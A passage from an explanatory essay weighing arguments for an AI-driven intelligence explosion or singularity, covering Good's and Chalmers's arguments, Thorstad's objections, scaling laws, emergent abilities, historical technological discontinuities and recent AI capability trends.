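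Output growth has been roughly steady since about 1900, which is the most obvious argument against a continuing acceleration. Roodman replies that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, such as the European Enlightenment. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* similarly argues that 120 steady years are too few to rule out another rise. These are fair replies to anyone who calls a new acceleration impossible, but they give no reason to expect one at a particular time.

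### Signs an economist could look for now

The economist William Nordhaus asked how an approaching singularity would affect ordinary economic statistics. In his model, growth can take off if computers and software easily replace labour and other conventional inputs. Productivity growth should then accelerate, owners of capital should receive a growing share of income, and computers and software should make up a growing share of capital.

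Most of Nordhaus's tests failed on American data, including the one for productivity growth. The two shares were rising, as the theory requires, but so slowly that he thought they would take about a century to reach the levels a singularity implies. His data mostly predate today's AI systems, so the tests should be repeated. They are still a better method than fitting a date to past growth, because each test can fail long before the supposed singularity.

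More recent work on productivity gives no sign of acceleration either. Economists usually assume that productivity grows exponentially, with each gain proportional to the current level. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, found strong evidence across countries and periods that it grows by roughly constant amounts instead. If productivity starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year, growth is 2% in the first year but only 1% after 50 years. This evidence comes from economies in which people did nearly all the research, so it cannot show what automated research would do. But it makes a singularity harder to present as the continuation of a recent trend.

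### Kurzweil's accelerating returns

Kurzweil relies on a broader historical claim, the "law of accelerating returns". As Sandberg summarises it, evolution uses the products of each stage to create the next, first in biology and then in technology, and this produces exponential growth. Success also attracts more resources, so the growth rate rises too. The history consists of "paradigm shifts", or fundamental changes of method, and Kurzweil thinks their rate now doubles every decade.

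The evidence for this rate is a list of milestones, from early evolution to modern inventions. Such lists tend to show acceleration whoever compiles them, because people remember recent events in more detail than distant ones. A historian in 1900 might have listed the telegraph, the telephone and the electric light as separate milestones but counted thousands of years of toolmaking as one, and would have found change speeding up towards 1900.

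Two analyses of the turning points on Kurzweil's list reached different conclusions. The physicist Theodore Modis had collected the turning points from various sources and estimated how much each increased the complexity of the world. He concluded that complexity follows an S-curve and that we are about halfway up it. Kurzweil plotted the same data and found extremely rapid acceleration. Modis then criticised Kurzweil's method and questioned whether the data were independent, since sources that repeat one another's milestones add no new evidence.

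Other lists have given different dates. Gerald Hawkins fitted a formula to five "mindsteps" in human thought, and its dates converge on 2053. D. J. LePoire sorted discoveries in physics by subfield and found an S-curve with its midpoint in 1925, which would mean that physics progressed fastest a century ago.

In reply to the S-curve objection, Kurzweil accepts that each technology levels off but argues that a new one then takes over, as when transistors replaced vacuum tubes. Work by François Meyer and Jacques Vallée gives this some support. They found faster-than-exponential growth in fields such as power, speed and typesetting, made up of smaller S-curves for individual technologies. One technology levelling off is therefore weak evidence that progress as a whole will stop. But Kurzweil's reply only works if replacements keep arriving in time, and past replacements do not guarantee the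 next one. Meyer and Vallée expected the pattern to end, either through gentle regulation or in a catastrophe.

A steady exponential also has no special date, as Felten and Tyler objected. Kurzweil argues that the growth rate itself rises, but this does not solve the problem, because a double exponential is finite in every year too. The curve alone does not single out a date such as 2045. To get one, Kurzweil has to choose a threshold, and it may be reasonable to do so by, for example, comparing the power of computers with that of human brains.

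### When a past trend counts as evidence

Von Foerster's equation was a good forecast by the usual standards. It gave a formula for world population in advance, and the formula held for about 30 years. It failed because richer families had fewer children, so better technology no longer led to more people. This change was visible in birth rates and growth rates well before it was visible in total population. A long trend is therefore evidence about the future only if its causes are still operating, and the best way to check is to measure each causal link directly.

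In *1960* (Alexander, 2019), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that slowing population growth cancelled the singularity, and that AI might revive it by letting people turn money into researchers. AI Impacts also notes that limits based on human fertility might no longer apply if machines can replace human labour. A company could add researchers by buying chips to run more copies of an AI, without waiting 20 years for children to grow up.

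Kremer's findings would then be partly relevant again. They suggest that progress accelerates when better technology produces more researchers, at least at the slow growth rates of the past. The 30% annual growth considered in some AI forecasts is far outside that range. Population records also cannot show how much research one more copy of an AI system would add, or whether its discoveries would pay for enough further copies to keep progress accelerating.

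## Must a machine smarter than its makers build a smarter one still?

Some philosophers have argued for an intelligence explosion without relying on historical trends. They start from the passage in which Good claimed that an ultraintelligent machine would "unquestionably" set one off. Spelled out, his reasoning has seven steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
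2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine is better at designing machines than any person.
4. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine.
5. So that machine can design a machine more intelligent than itself.
6. The same reasoning applies to each successor, so every machine can design a more intelligent one.
7. So machines will leave human intelligence far behind.

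Step 1 is a definition, and few people would dispute step 2. Step 5 is the first doubtful step, because a better designer might only be a faster or cheaper one. If people had already found the best possible design, the machine would only find the same design more quickly. Step 6 doesn't follow from the definition either. Good defined the first machine as better than people at everything, including design, but this doesn't make its successor a better designer than the first machine. Even if each machine did build a smarter one, their intelligence could stay below a fixed limit. For example, machines with an intelligence of 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on would each surpass their makers without ever reaching 2.

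### A stricter version

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) set out the argument in separate premises so that critics have to say which one they reject. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for superintelligence. The first premise covers the step to AI, the second the step from AI to AI+, and the third the step from AI+ to AI++.

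| Premise | Where it leads | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| There will be AI | To the level of an average human | Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, and the brain is a physical system that engineers could in principle emulate |
| If there is AI, there will be AI+ | Past the most intelligent human | Developers can probably improve the method that produced the first AI |
| If there is AI+, there will be AI++ | As far above the smartest human as that human is above a mouse | The proportionality thesis |

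Chalmers allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others. His conclusion holds only if nothing stops capable systems from using their abilities. War or a shortage of resources could stop them, but he thinks the most likely obstacle is that people or machines will choose not to build a successor.

Whether the second premise holds depends on how the first AI is created. A more exact emulation of a brain would not be cleverer than the brain, and ordinary human reproduction can't be refined to produce geniuses. Machine learning looks more promising, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

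The third premise is the intelligence explosion itself, which depends on the proportionality thesis that a gain in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose people have an intelligence of 100 and the best machine they can design has 110. That machine is 10% more intelligent than its makers, so under the thesis it can design a machine at least 10% more intelligent than their best, with an intelligence of at least 121. The next machine reaches at least 133, and after 49 generations intelligence has grown more than a hundredfold.

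This repairs step 7 of the original argument, because the gains no longer shrink. The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that ever smaller improvements approach a limit. Chalmers answered in a 2012 reply to his commentators, also titled *The Singularity*, that his premise already requires a minimum gain per generation, so McDermott would have to argue against the proportionality thesis itself. Chalmers was disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries concentrated on the thesis, since he suspected that his whole argument might depend on it.

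The thesis doesn't specify how long each generation takes. If every generation takes equally long, steady gains of 10% produce only exponential growth. Chalmers expects short generations because the machines would run on much faster hardware than brains, but he expects physical limits to keep growth from becoming literally infinite.

A teacher in an audience at Berkeley showed how much the argument depends on proportionality. A superteacher trained to surpass every existing teacher at every part of the job would also be better at training teachers. It could therefore train an even better teacher, and a "teaching explosion" should follow. Chalmers suggests that it wouldn't, because a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who teach 10% better, and because brains have a limited capacity. AI designers might avoid the capacity limit by building larger or different machines, but they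 would still need evidence that better designers produce proportionately better machines.

### What would have to be measured

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treats proportionality as a question about returns on investment. An AI system puts mental work into better algorithms or more computing power, which then let it do more mental work. He calls the yield "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and compares it to k in a nuclear reactor, the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to. If k is below 1 for AI, each round of improvement leads to a smaller one and progress fizzles out. If k is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up economic growth. An explosion needs a k well above 1 and returns that arrive quickly.

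The speed of the returns matters as much as their size. The first reactor, which started up in Chicago in 1942, had a k of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes because a small share of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If all the neutrons had emerged immediately, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second with the same k. Ord's generation time corresponds to this delay. The reactor is only an illustration and doesn't provide an estimate of k for AI.

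Past investments in intelligence have had very different returns, so history does not settle the question either. The ratings of chess programs rose linearly while their computing power grew exponentially. Evolution, by contrast, did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Yudkowsky warned against choosing whichever case fits the conclusion one already favours. He wanted each side to write down a model of what causes the returns, precise enough that these records could refute it.

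Bostrom split the question into two quantities in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). As Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, sets it out, the formula is

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the effort it takes to add one more unit of intelligence. Suppose AI systems do the design work, so optimisation power is proportional to their intelligence, I. Intelligence then grows linearly if recalcitrance also rises in proportion to I, exponentially if recalcitrance stays constant, and hyperbolically if it falls as 1/I. Bostrom assumed the last case, and intelligence in his model becomes infinite after 18 months.

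### Five reasons for doubt

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may come close to the human level. He disputes only the growth in intelligence that is supposed to follow. He called the assumptions about growth "implausible" in an earlier version of *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2022), but "undersupported" in the published version, which is easier to defend.

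He first argues that the claim of a singularity needs strong evidence because it starts with a low probability. It would be extraordinary for growth to keep accelerating until machines exceed people in intelligence as much as people exceed mice.

Thorstad's second reason is that good ideas get harder to find once the easy ones are taken. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research. By the 2000s they approved less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the research needed to double the number of transistors on a chip rose eighteenfold. Thorstad argues that AI systems doing research would face the same difficulty, because it lies in the problems and not in whoever works on them.

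The third reason is that bottlenecks limit how much a whole process can speed up. If nine-tenths of a program's running time were eliminated and the rest stayed the same, the program would run only ten times faster. AI research also involves mining, building factories and generating power, and all of these would have to speed up together.

The fourth reason is physical. The transistors on the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, the chips are hard to cool, and a new factory costs billions of dollars.

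Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it, since exponential increases in computing power have brought at best linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33-million-fold in 50 years, but he doubts that anyone would call today's computers 33 million times as intelligent as those of 1972.

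The arguments about ideas and computing power count directly against the proportionality thesis. Bottlenecks and physical limits mostly affect how fast improvement goes and where it ends. A ceiling would refute Chalmers only if it lay below superintelligence, and he thinks it unlikely that evolution stopped near the highest intelligence physics allows.

Chalmers offered one piece of evidence for proportionality. He suggested that Alan Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that gains will stay proportionate over many generations. The example also conflates intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have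 been more intelligent without being able to design a computer. If the example is restated in terms of design ability alone, it still fails, because Turing's machines did not obviously have any ability to design things. These objections seem decisive against the example, but they don't settle whether proportionality is true.

Thorstad, arguing against Bostrom, sorts the reasons for expecting low recalcitrance into three groups. Some are believable but modest, such as training an AI on the whole Library of Congress or running it on better hardware. Others, such as a single software insight that produces superintelligence, only restate the hope that an explosion will happen. The third group consists of a historical claim. Bostrom asked readers to suppose that AI systems had doubled in capacity every 18 months, roughly in line with past progress in chips and software, while effort stayed about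 constant. Recalcitrance would then have fallen in inverse proportion to the system's intelligence. But research effort on chips rose enormously over this period, and doubling the number of transistors does not amount to doubling intelligence.

### How much growth the hypothesis needs

Progress can accelerate even as ideas get harder to find, if research effort grows faster than the difficulty. A commenter made this point on *Summary*, an Effective Altruism Forum digest of Thorstad's paper. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, it grew about three-million-fold, while the research needed for each doubling grew only eighteenfold. If the chips had done the research themselves, and their research output had grown only with the cube root of their transistor count, that output would have grown more than a hundredfold, far more than the difficulty did.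 These figures don't show how much research a better chip would actually do, and answering the same question about AI systems requires evidence from AI research.

The same commenter thought that the strongest arguments for an explosion depend on research labour becoming ever cheaper, as in Ord's model, rather than on intelligence. AI systems might then do far more intellectual work than people even if no single system were orders of magnitude smarter. The commenter also argued that the claim was not extraordinary because long-run economic growth looks hyperbolic. This argument is less convincing, because growth has been roughly steady since about 1900.

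Other comments in the *Summary* discussion objected that Thorstad demands more growth than the hypothesis requires. He insists that acceleration be "sustained", but they argued that a few days might be enough if people were no longer the most intelligent agents afterward. A reply that appears to be Thorstad's compares a brief acceleration to population growth between 1800 and 2000, which was impressive but not a break with history. It adds that one or two sudden leaps could still produce superintelligence, but the argument would then no longer depend on recursive self-improvement.

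An explosion requires a large increase in intelligence, but the growth doesn't have to last long if it is fast enough. It may not have to be very fast either. Thorstad thinks exponential growth is often too slow to count as an explosion and notes that intelligence doubling every two years would take 20 years to grow a thousandfold. But Chalmers allowed decades for this step, so 20 years would be fast enough for him. Thorstad's case is therefore stronger against Bostrom's 18 months than against Chalmers's slower timeline.

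### Do hard problems make extra intelligence useless?

Another objection, from computer science, is that the computation needed to solve many problems grows much faster than the size of the problem. The standard example is finding the shortest route through a list of cities. The known methods that guarantee the best route can take exponentially longer as the list grows.

The writer Ramez Naam applied this to the design of minds in two posts, which the essayist Gwern quotes and disputes in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. Naam concluded that if the difficulty of designing an intelligence grows with the square of its level, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design an AI only 70% as intelligent as itself.

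Naam's 70% figure seems to be a mistake. It would follow if the team could reach only a level of 1, but the team reached 2. A designer twice as able as the team could reach a level √2, or 1.41, times as high, so the AI should reach 2.8. Later generations would reach 3.4 and 3.7, approaching 4 without passing it. A model in Naam's second post levels off in the same way, starting from an intelligence of 1 that can build an intelligence of 2.

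But the ceiling depends on every designer starting from scratch with the same computing power. Gwern objects that an AI could easily copy itself and use more computers. If each designer continued the previous one's work, the same square law would give linear growth with no ceiling. If the number of copies also rose in proportion to their intelligence, growth would be exponential.

Gwern also sets out a broader argument that AI will make little difference. Most useful tasks are hard in this technical sense, so even the best thinker can handle only slightly larger cases than its rivals. Slightly larger cases bring slightly greater rewards, and the long-term effects of these are small too. Gwern rejects every step:

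- Hard problems often have easy approximate solutions. Researchers have found a route through 1.9 million cities that is within 0.05% of the shortest possible one.
- Two solvers that face the same growth in difficulty can still differ in speed by orders of magnitude.
- Small advantages can bring large rewards, as when a runner wins a race by a fraction of a second.
- Advantages also accumulate. Chess players have Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players' scores. Magnus Carlsen's peak was about 2,882, and in 2016 the program Komodo stood at about 3,358. The gap implies that Komodo would win about 94% of single games but 99.8% of five-game matches.

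These replies refute the claim that extra intelligence would hardly matter, but they give less support to the claim that there would be an intelligence explosion. Beating Carlsen at chess does not make Komodo any better at designing chess programs. Gwern adds that Good's and Vinge's arguments don't require intelligence to grow forever, only to end up well above the human level. That is fair, but we can't use complexity theory to work out where improvement would end.

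### A scale on which "proportionate" means something

The proportionality thesis compares percentages, so it needs a scale on which percentages are meaningful. Chess ratings don't provide one. Komodo's rating is 17% higher than Carlsen's, but adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would cut that lead to 12% without changing any predicted results, which depend only on the differences between ratings. If skill is measured instead by the odds of winning, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, Komodo is about 15 times as good as Carlsen.

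As with time horizons, the choice of scale changes the apparent shape of progress. If computing power doubles every year and each doubling adds 60 rating points, ratings rise in a straight line, but the odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by about 41% a year. Thorstad's contrast between exponential growth in computing power and linear gains in chess is therefore partly a result of the rating scale. Some of the contrast remains, because the odds still grow more slowly than computing power, which grows by 100% a year.

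Whether recalcitrance rises or falls also depends on how progress is measured. Between 1971 and 2014, the research needed to double the number of transistors on a chip rose eighteenfold, so recalcitrance rose if one unit of progress is a doubling. But the later doublings added so many more transistors that the research needed for each additional one fell more than a hundred-thousandfold, so recalcitrance fell if the unit is a fixed number of transistors.

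Chalmers recognised that if his argument works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, perhaps a logarithmic one. He asks for a measure that fits our intuitive idea of intelligence, but we can't tell by intuition whether the chess engine Komodo is 17% better than Magnus Carlsen or 15 times as good.

His other answer replaces intelligence with two specific capacities. The first, G, has to amplify itself, so that systems with more of it can build systems with proportionately more again. Programming ability is a candidate. The second, H, is something people care about, such as scientific reasoning, and it has to rise when G rises enough. Otherwise, programming ability could explode without improving the ability to make peace. This version clarifies what has to be shown, but it still needs a scale for G. The cost of a given amount of research would be a better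 scale than a test score, because halving that cost has a definite meaning.

### Definitions and data

Definitions and logic settle only a few of the premises. An ultraintelligent machine is by definition a better designer than any person. Intelligence that grows by at least a fixed percentage at each step will, as a matter of logic, eventually pass any level. Deciding what to measure is also a conceptual choice, which researchers have to make before they collect data.

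Only data can settle the remaining premises, which concern whether a machine can surpass its own design, whether its gains stay proportionate over dozens of generations, how long a generation takes, and whether other abilities improve along with design. Researchers could test proportionality by giving two AI systems of different ability the same computing power and time to build a successor. If the better system's successor led the other successor by much less than its maker led the other maker, the thesis would fail at that level. A single comparison would have the same weakness as the Turing example, so researchers would have to repeat it as the systems improved.

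## Can scaling alone produce a discontinuity?

The scaling argument starts from better data than the philosophical arguments do. Researchers have trained hundreds of language models of different sizes and found that prediction error falls with size in a regular way. A formula fitted to this decline is called a scaling law. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic form:

L(C) = L∞ + A·C^(−α)

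L is the loss, which is low when the model gave a high probability to the text that actually came next. C is the computing power spent on training. L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited computing power, because nobody can predict every next word. A sets the size of the reducible loss, and the exponent α sets how fast it shrinks as C grows.

### How fast the error falls

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) published the best-known early measurements in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and found an α of about 0.05 for computing power. At that rate, ten times the computing power cuts the reducible error by about 11% (10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89), and halving the error takes about a million times the computing power. Their formula had no floor, so these figures apply to the whole loss,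 although Kaplan and colleagues expected the curve to flatten before the loss reached zero.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, split the error by cause:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, and D is the amount of training text, counted in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. E is the floor, the error that would remain however large N and D became. The N term is the error from the model's limited size, and the D term is the error from its limited training text. The researchers trained more than 400 models and concluded that size and text should grow in equal proportion, whereas Kaplan's team had recommended using most of any increase in computing power to make models larger. They tested this with Chinchilla, which had a quarter of the parameters of an earlier model, Gopher, and was trained on four times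 as much text. Chinchilla used the same computing power and clearly outperformed Gopher.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) later found in *Chinchilla Scaling* that the published numbers fitted the data badly, partly because the fitting program had stopped too early. Their corrected exponents are 0.35 for model size and 0.37 for the amount of training text. If both grow together, the exponent for computing power is about 0.18, so ten times the computing power cuts the reducible error by 34%.

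| Computing power | Whole loss, Kaplan and colleagues | Reducible loss, Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 89 | 66 |
| 100 | 79 | 44 |
| 1,000 | 71 | 29 |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 9 |

The larger cut applies only to the reducible part of the loss, which is much smaller than the whole. For Chinchilla, the corrected formula gives a loss of 1.97, of which only 0.16 is reducible. Ten times the computing power would therefore lower the whole loss by less than 3%.

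Both curves are smooth, and each tenfold increase removes less error than the one before. If computing power grows by a constant percentage every year, the reducible error shrinks by a constant percentage every year, with no sudden jump. Even if computing power became infinite on some date, the loss would only reach its floor. The formula is an empirical fit, so it might fail outside the range in which researchers have tested it.

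### What the argument has to add

To argue from a scaling law to a singularity, one must also show that lower prediction error leads to abilities that matter, that computing power and data will keep growing, and that better AI will make them grow faster.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, reports in its list of findings, *Our latest work* (2026), that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. Capacity for running AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold. If the largest training runs also grew 2.6-fold a year, the corrected formula implies that reducible error would fall by about 16% a year.

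AI companies' spending on computing cannot keep rising as fast as it has. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Four more years of fourfold growth would take Anthropic's spending to about $10 trillion a year, nearly a tenth of today's world output. Growth in computing power would have to slow long before then unless AI greatly enlarged the economy or chips became much cheaper.

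Training text could also run short. Under Hoffmann's rule, ten times the computing power calls for about three times the text. If developers had never found more than the 1.4 trillion tokens used to train Chinchilla, nearly half of Chinchilla's reducible error would have remained however large they made the model. They have since found far more text, but any limit on the supply would leave some reducible error that a larger model could not remove.

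Whether a singularity occurs depends mostly on how AI ability feeds back into the growth of computing power, which the scaling law does not describe. Suppose, for illustration, that ability grows as C^0.18, where C is computing power. If AI earns money in proportion to its ability, and all of the money buys chips, then dC/dt = kC^0.18. Because the exponent is below 1, computing power grows more slowly than exponentially. If, under the same scaling law, better AI instead raises the percentage growth rate of computing power in proportion to its ability, then dC/dt = kC^1.18, which has a finite-time singularity.

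The recent acceleration in AI revenue could come from a shift in market share rather than from such a feedback. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, and Anthropic's share of the total was rising. When two companies each grow at a constant rate, their combined growth rate rises toward that of the faster one as its share increases.

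### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Abilities could still jump while the loss falls smoothly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and lists dozens of examples. On a test of simple arithmetic, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero, and scores rose sharply from that size.

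The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of word meaning, and its developers suspected that the model's design was to blame. Google's PaLM later beat chance with a broadly similar design and about eight times as much computing power. Failure at one scale is therefore weak evidence that a larger model of the same kind will fail.

Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps mostly come from how researchers score the answers. The jumps disappeared on four tasks when they used a smoother measure, according to *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024). Suppose a task has a ten-digit answer and earns a point only if every digit is right. If errors are independent, a model that gets 50% of digits right solves 0.1% of the problems. At 80% it solves 11%, and at 95% it solves 60%. As accuracy per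 digit improves steadily, the score stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply.

Wei's team had already found that on six tasks where small models' scores were flat, their loss on the correct answers was improving with scale. The team considered all-or-nothing scoring an incomplete explanation, because jumps also appear on multiple-choice tests, where an answer has no string of digits that must all be right.

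Smooth measures can also mislead. Du and colleagues object to the Brier score, the measure Schaeffer's team used, which adds up the squared gaps between a model's probabilities and the right answer. On a test with four options per question, each correct equally often, a model that always gives the first option a probability of 100% has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75, which is better because lower scores mean smaller gaps. Neither model has learned anything about the questions, so a smooth improvement from 1.5 to 0.75 would not show that an ability was developing.

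More recent reviews have not settled the dispute. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes abrupt improvements on particular tasks, which are hard to predict from smaller models. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) criticises definitions that depend on surprise, because they leave out the mechanisms inside the model. If researchers had only trained large models, they would have seen no jumps, but the models would have had the same abilities.

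Whether a jump has practical effects matters more to the scaling argument than whether a better measure would have revealed its approach. Someone who needs all ten digits of an answer to be correct gets little from a model at 50% accuracy and a lot from one at 99%. So smooth scaling can produce a discontinuity in a particular use of AI. But accuracy then levels off near 100%, and crossing the threshold does not speed up the next improvement. A threshold could start an acceleration only if the new ability increased the inputs to AI progress, as the ability to do AI research might. A scaling law for prediction error does not show at what level of error that would happen.

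### What ten times the computing power buys

Other fields have longer records of what computing power achieves. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, studied chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. In each, exponential growth in computing power went with roughly linear gains. Ten times the computing power brought

- 242 rating points in chess and 246 in Go,
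- three-day temperature forecasts that were a third of a degree more accurate,
- 6.7 more points out of 100 in predicting the shapes of proteins, and
- a success rate 43 percentage points higher in the oil company BP's drilling, if wells had not also become harder to find.

Computing power accounted for 49% to 94% of the variation in performance. The protein result rests on only five observations, and the drilling trend cannot continue for long because a success rate cannot exceed 100%. There is stronger support for the economic warning that once chips stop getting cheaper, each equal gain in performance will cost several times as much as the last.

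As with the ratings of Carlsen and Komodo, however, whether the gains are linear depends on the scale. Measured by the odds of winning, the same chess gains follow a power law with an exponent of 0.6. Thompson and colleagues also fitted a power law directly to the same programs' ratings and got an exponent of 0.05. The objection has less force for weather forecasts, since a degree is the same size at every temperature.

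*General capability* (Lewis 2026) extends this objection to AI as a whole. It argues that a higher score on any available scale usually means a better model, but we can't tell from the score how much better. Prediction error has the same problem, because nobody knows how much capability a given fall in it adds. Diminishing returns in prediction error are therefore poor evidence of diminishing returns in usefulness. The same problem equally weakens any argument that infers a singularity from a chart of scores.

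### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts looked for discontinuities in the history of technology. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) reports on 37 or 38 trends (she gives both figures), from building heights to the speed of crossing the Atlantic. The group measured the size of each jump in years of progress at the earlier pace.

| Kind of jump | Events |
|---|---|
| Large and clear: more than 100 years of progress | 10 |
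| Moderate and clear: 10 to 100 years | 5 |
| At least 10 years, but against an uncertain earlier trend | 48 |

About 32% of the trends had at least one large, clear jump. This is more like an upper bound than an estimate for technology in general, since the group picked many of the trends because they seemed discontinuous. *A prior for technological discontinuities* discusses a separate check of 50 technologies, which found big discontinuities in 12.

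Some of the jumps came from new physics. Explosives took about a thousand years to go from half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power, and the first nuclear weapons then reached about 4,500 times. Other jumps came from steady progress that crossed a threshold. Aeroplanes became faster year by year, but they could not set the record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. Two pilots did so in 1919, averaging about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Someone who tracked the range and speed of aircraft could have seen the jump coming. The Atlantic crossing is the closest historical parallel to an emergent ability.

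In one case, the sizes of British warships followed something close to a hyperbola, with an apparent singularity in the late 1860s, when the curve would have reached infinity. The *Great Eastern*, a giant passenger ship, was launched about a decade before that date. It was some 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of the hyperbola. It never filled its holds and ran at a loss, and nobody built a larger ship for about forty years.

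Neither of the two AI trends in the collection had a substantial jump. Progress in computer chess was so smooth that a 2008 program four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, the image-recognition system that helped start the current era of AI, was only a few years ahead of a short earlier trend. Two cases are too few to show that AI progress never jumps. Grace also noticed that 15 of the trends had a sharp change in growth rate, and that in 14 of these a change coincided with a discontinuity. A jump may be a sign of faster progress to come, though she calls this a quick observation that needs checking.

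### Did AI progress bend upward in 2024?

AI progress may have sped up in 2024. Epoch AI combines dozens of benchmarks into a single index of capability. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change to April 2024, when the best score on the index began to rise by about 15 points a year instead of 8. The early scores are very uncertain.

Epoch AI's later analysis, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), compared eight possible curves on four measures, including METR's time horizon. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a specific date. Epoch AI fitted each curve to early data and checked how well it predicted later results. Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. A pair of straight lines described those three best, with one line for ordinary models and another for reasoning models, which work through intermediate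 steps before they answer. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves also did well, so the test does not rule out a continuing acceleration.

Later scores can help distinguish a single increase in pace from a continuing acceleration. In Epoch AI's table, the top score for a reasoning model rose from 136.6 points in September 2024 to 150.0 in August 2025 and 162.5 in June 2026, or about 15 points a year in both periods. Progress through mid-2026 therefore appears to have sped up once and then continued at a steady rate, although the scores are uncertain by roughly three points either way, which could hide a modest acceleration.

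Lewis suspects the bend may come from the measurements. Many new benchmarks appeared around 2024, mostly in mathematics, programming and reasoning, where the new models were strongest. He estimates that these benchmarks separate models of similar ability about one and a half times as sharply as older ones do, which could make steady progress look faster. The fourth measure in Epoch AI's study, a set of unusual programming tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration, which fits this account. Epoch AI suggests this could instead be because WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, or because there is only about a year of data from before the reasoning models.

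Even if the bend is real, it is not evidence that scaling alone can produce a discontinuity. It coincided with more training on problems with checkable answers and more computing power spent on each answer. The gains were concentrated in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. High index scores also don't guarantee useful work. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models at the top of its index. None met the standard it expects of employees.

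Another upward bend may have begun in 2026. On Anthropic's version of the index, its Claude Mythos model made about six months' worth of progress in two months, but outside estimates put it roughly on trend on Epoch AI's version. Todd thought the most likely explanations were chance and an unusually large increase in the computing power used for training. According to Globaia, METR had estimated by November that progress at Anthropic had about doubled, but acknowledged that the public had to rely on METR's judgment more than would be ideal.

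A company can produce only a small jump by training one model with far more computing power than the trend predicts. If computing power normally grows 2.6-fold a year, a training run five times larger than expected is about 20 months ahead of schedule. AI Impacts counts a jump as a discontinuity only if it is at least ten years ahead, which would take a run about 14,000 times larger than expected. No company could suddenly obtain that many chips, so a jump of that size would need a new method or an ability that appears abruptly at some threshold.

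## What happens as AI systems make fewer and fewer errors?

The precision argument applies the arithmetic of all-or-nothing scoring to whole tasks. Suppose a task has n steps, an AI system gets each step right with probability p, and a single error ruins everything. The chance of success is then p^n. Setting it equal to one half gives the number of steps that the system completes half the time:

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

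| Accuracy at each step | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 100 |
| 99.999% | 69,314 | 1,005 |

From the first row to the last, accuracy rises by less than one percentage point, while the length of the task grows a thousandfold. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses the same formula to argue that tests of short tasks can hide progress. When a model's accuracy rises from 99.9% to 99.99%, its score on such a test barely changes, but it can finish tasks ten times as long.

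As p approaches 1, n goes to infinity. But the formula doesn't include time, so a singularity also depends on how quickly errors disappear. The next table starts with a 1% error rate and compares two ways it could fall.

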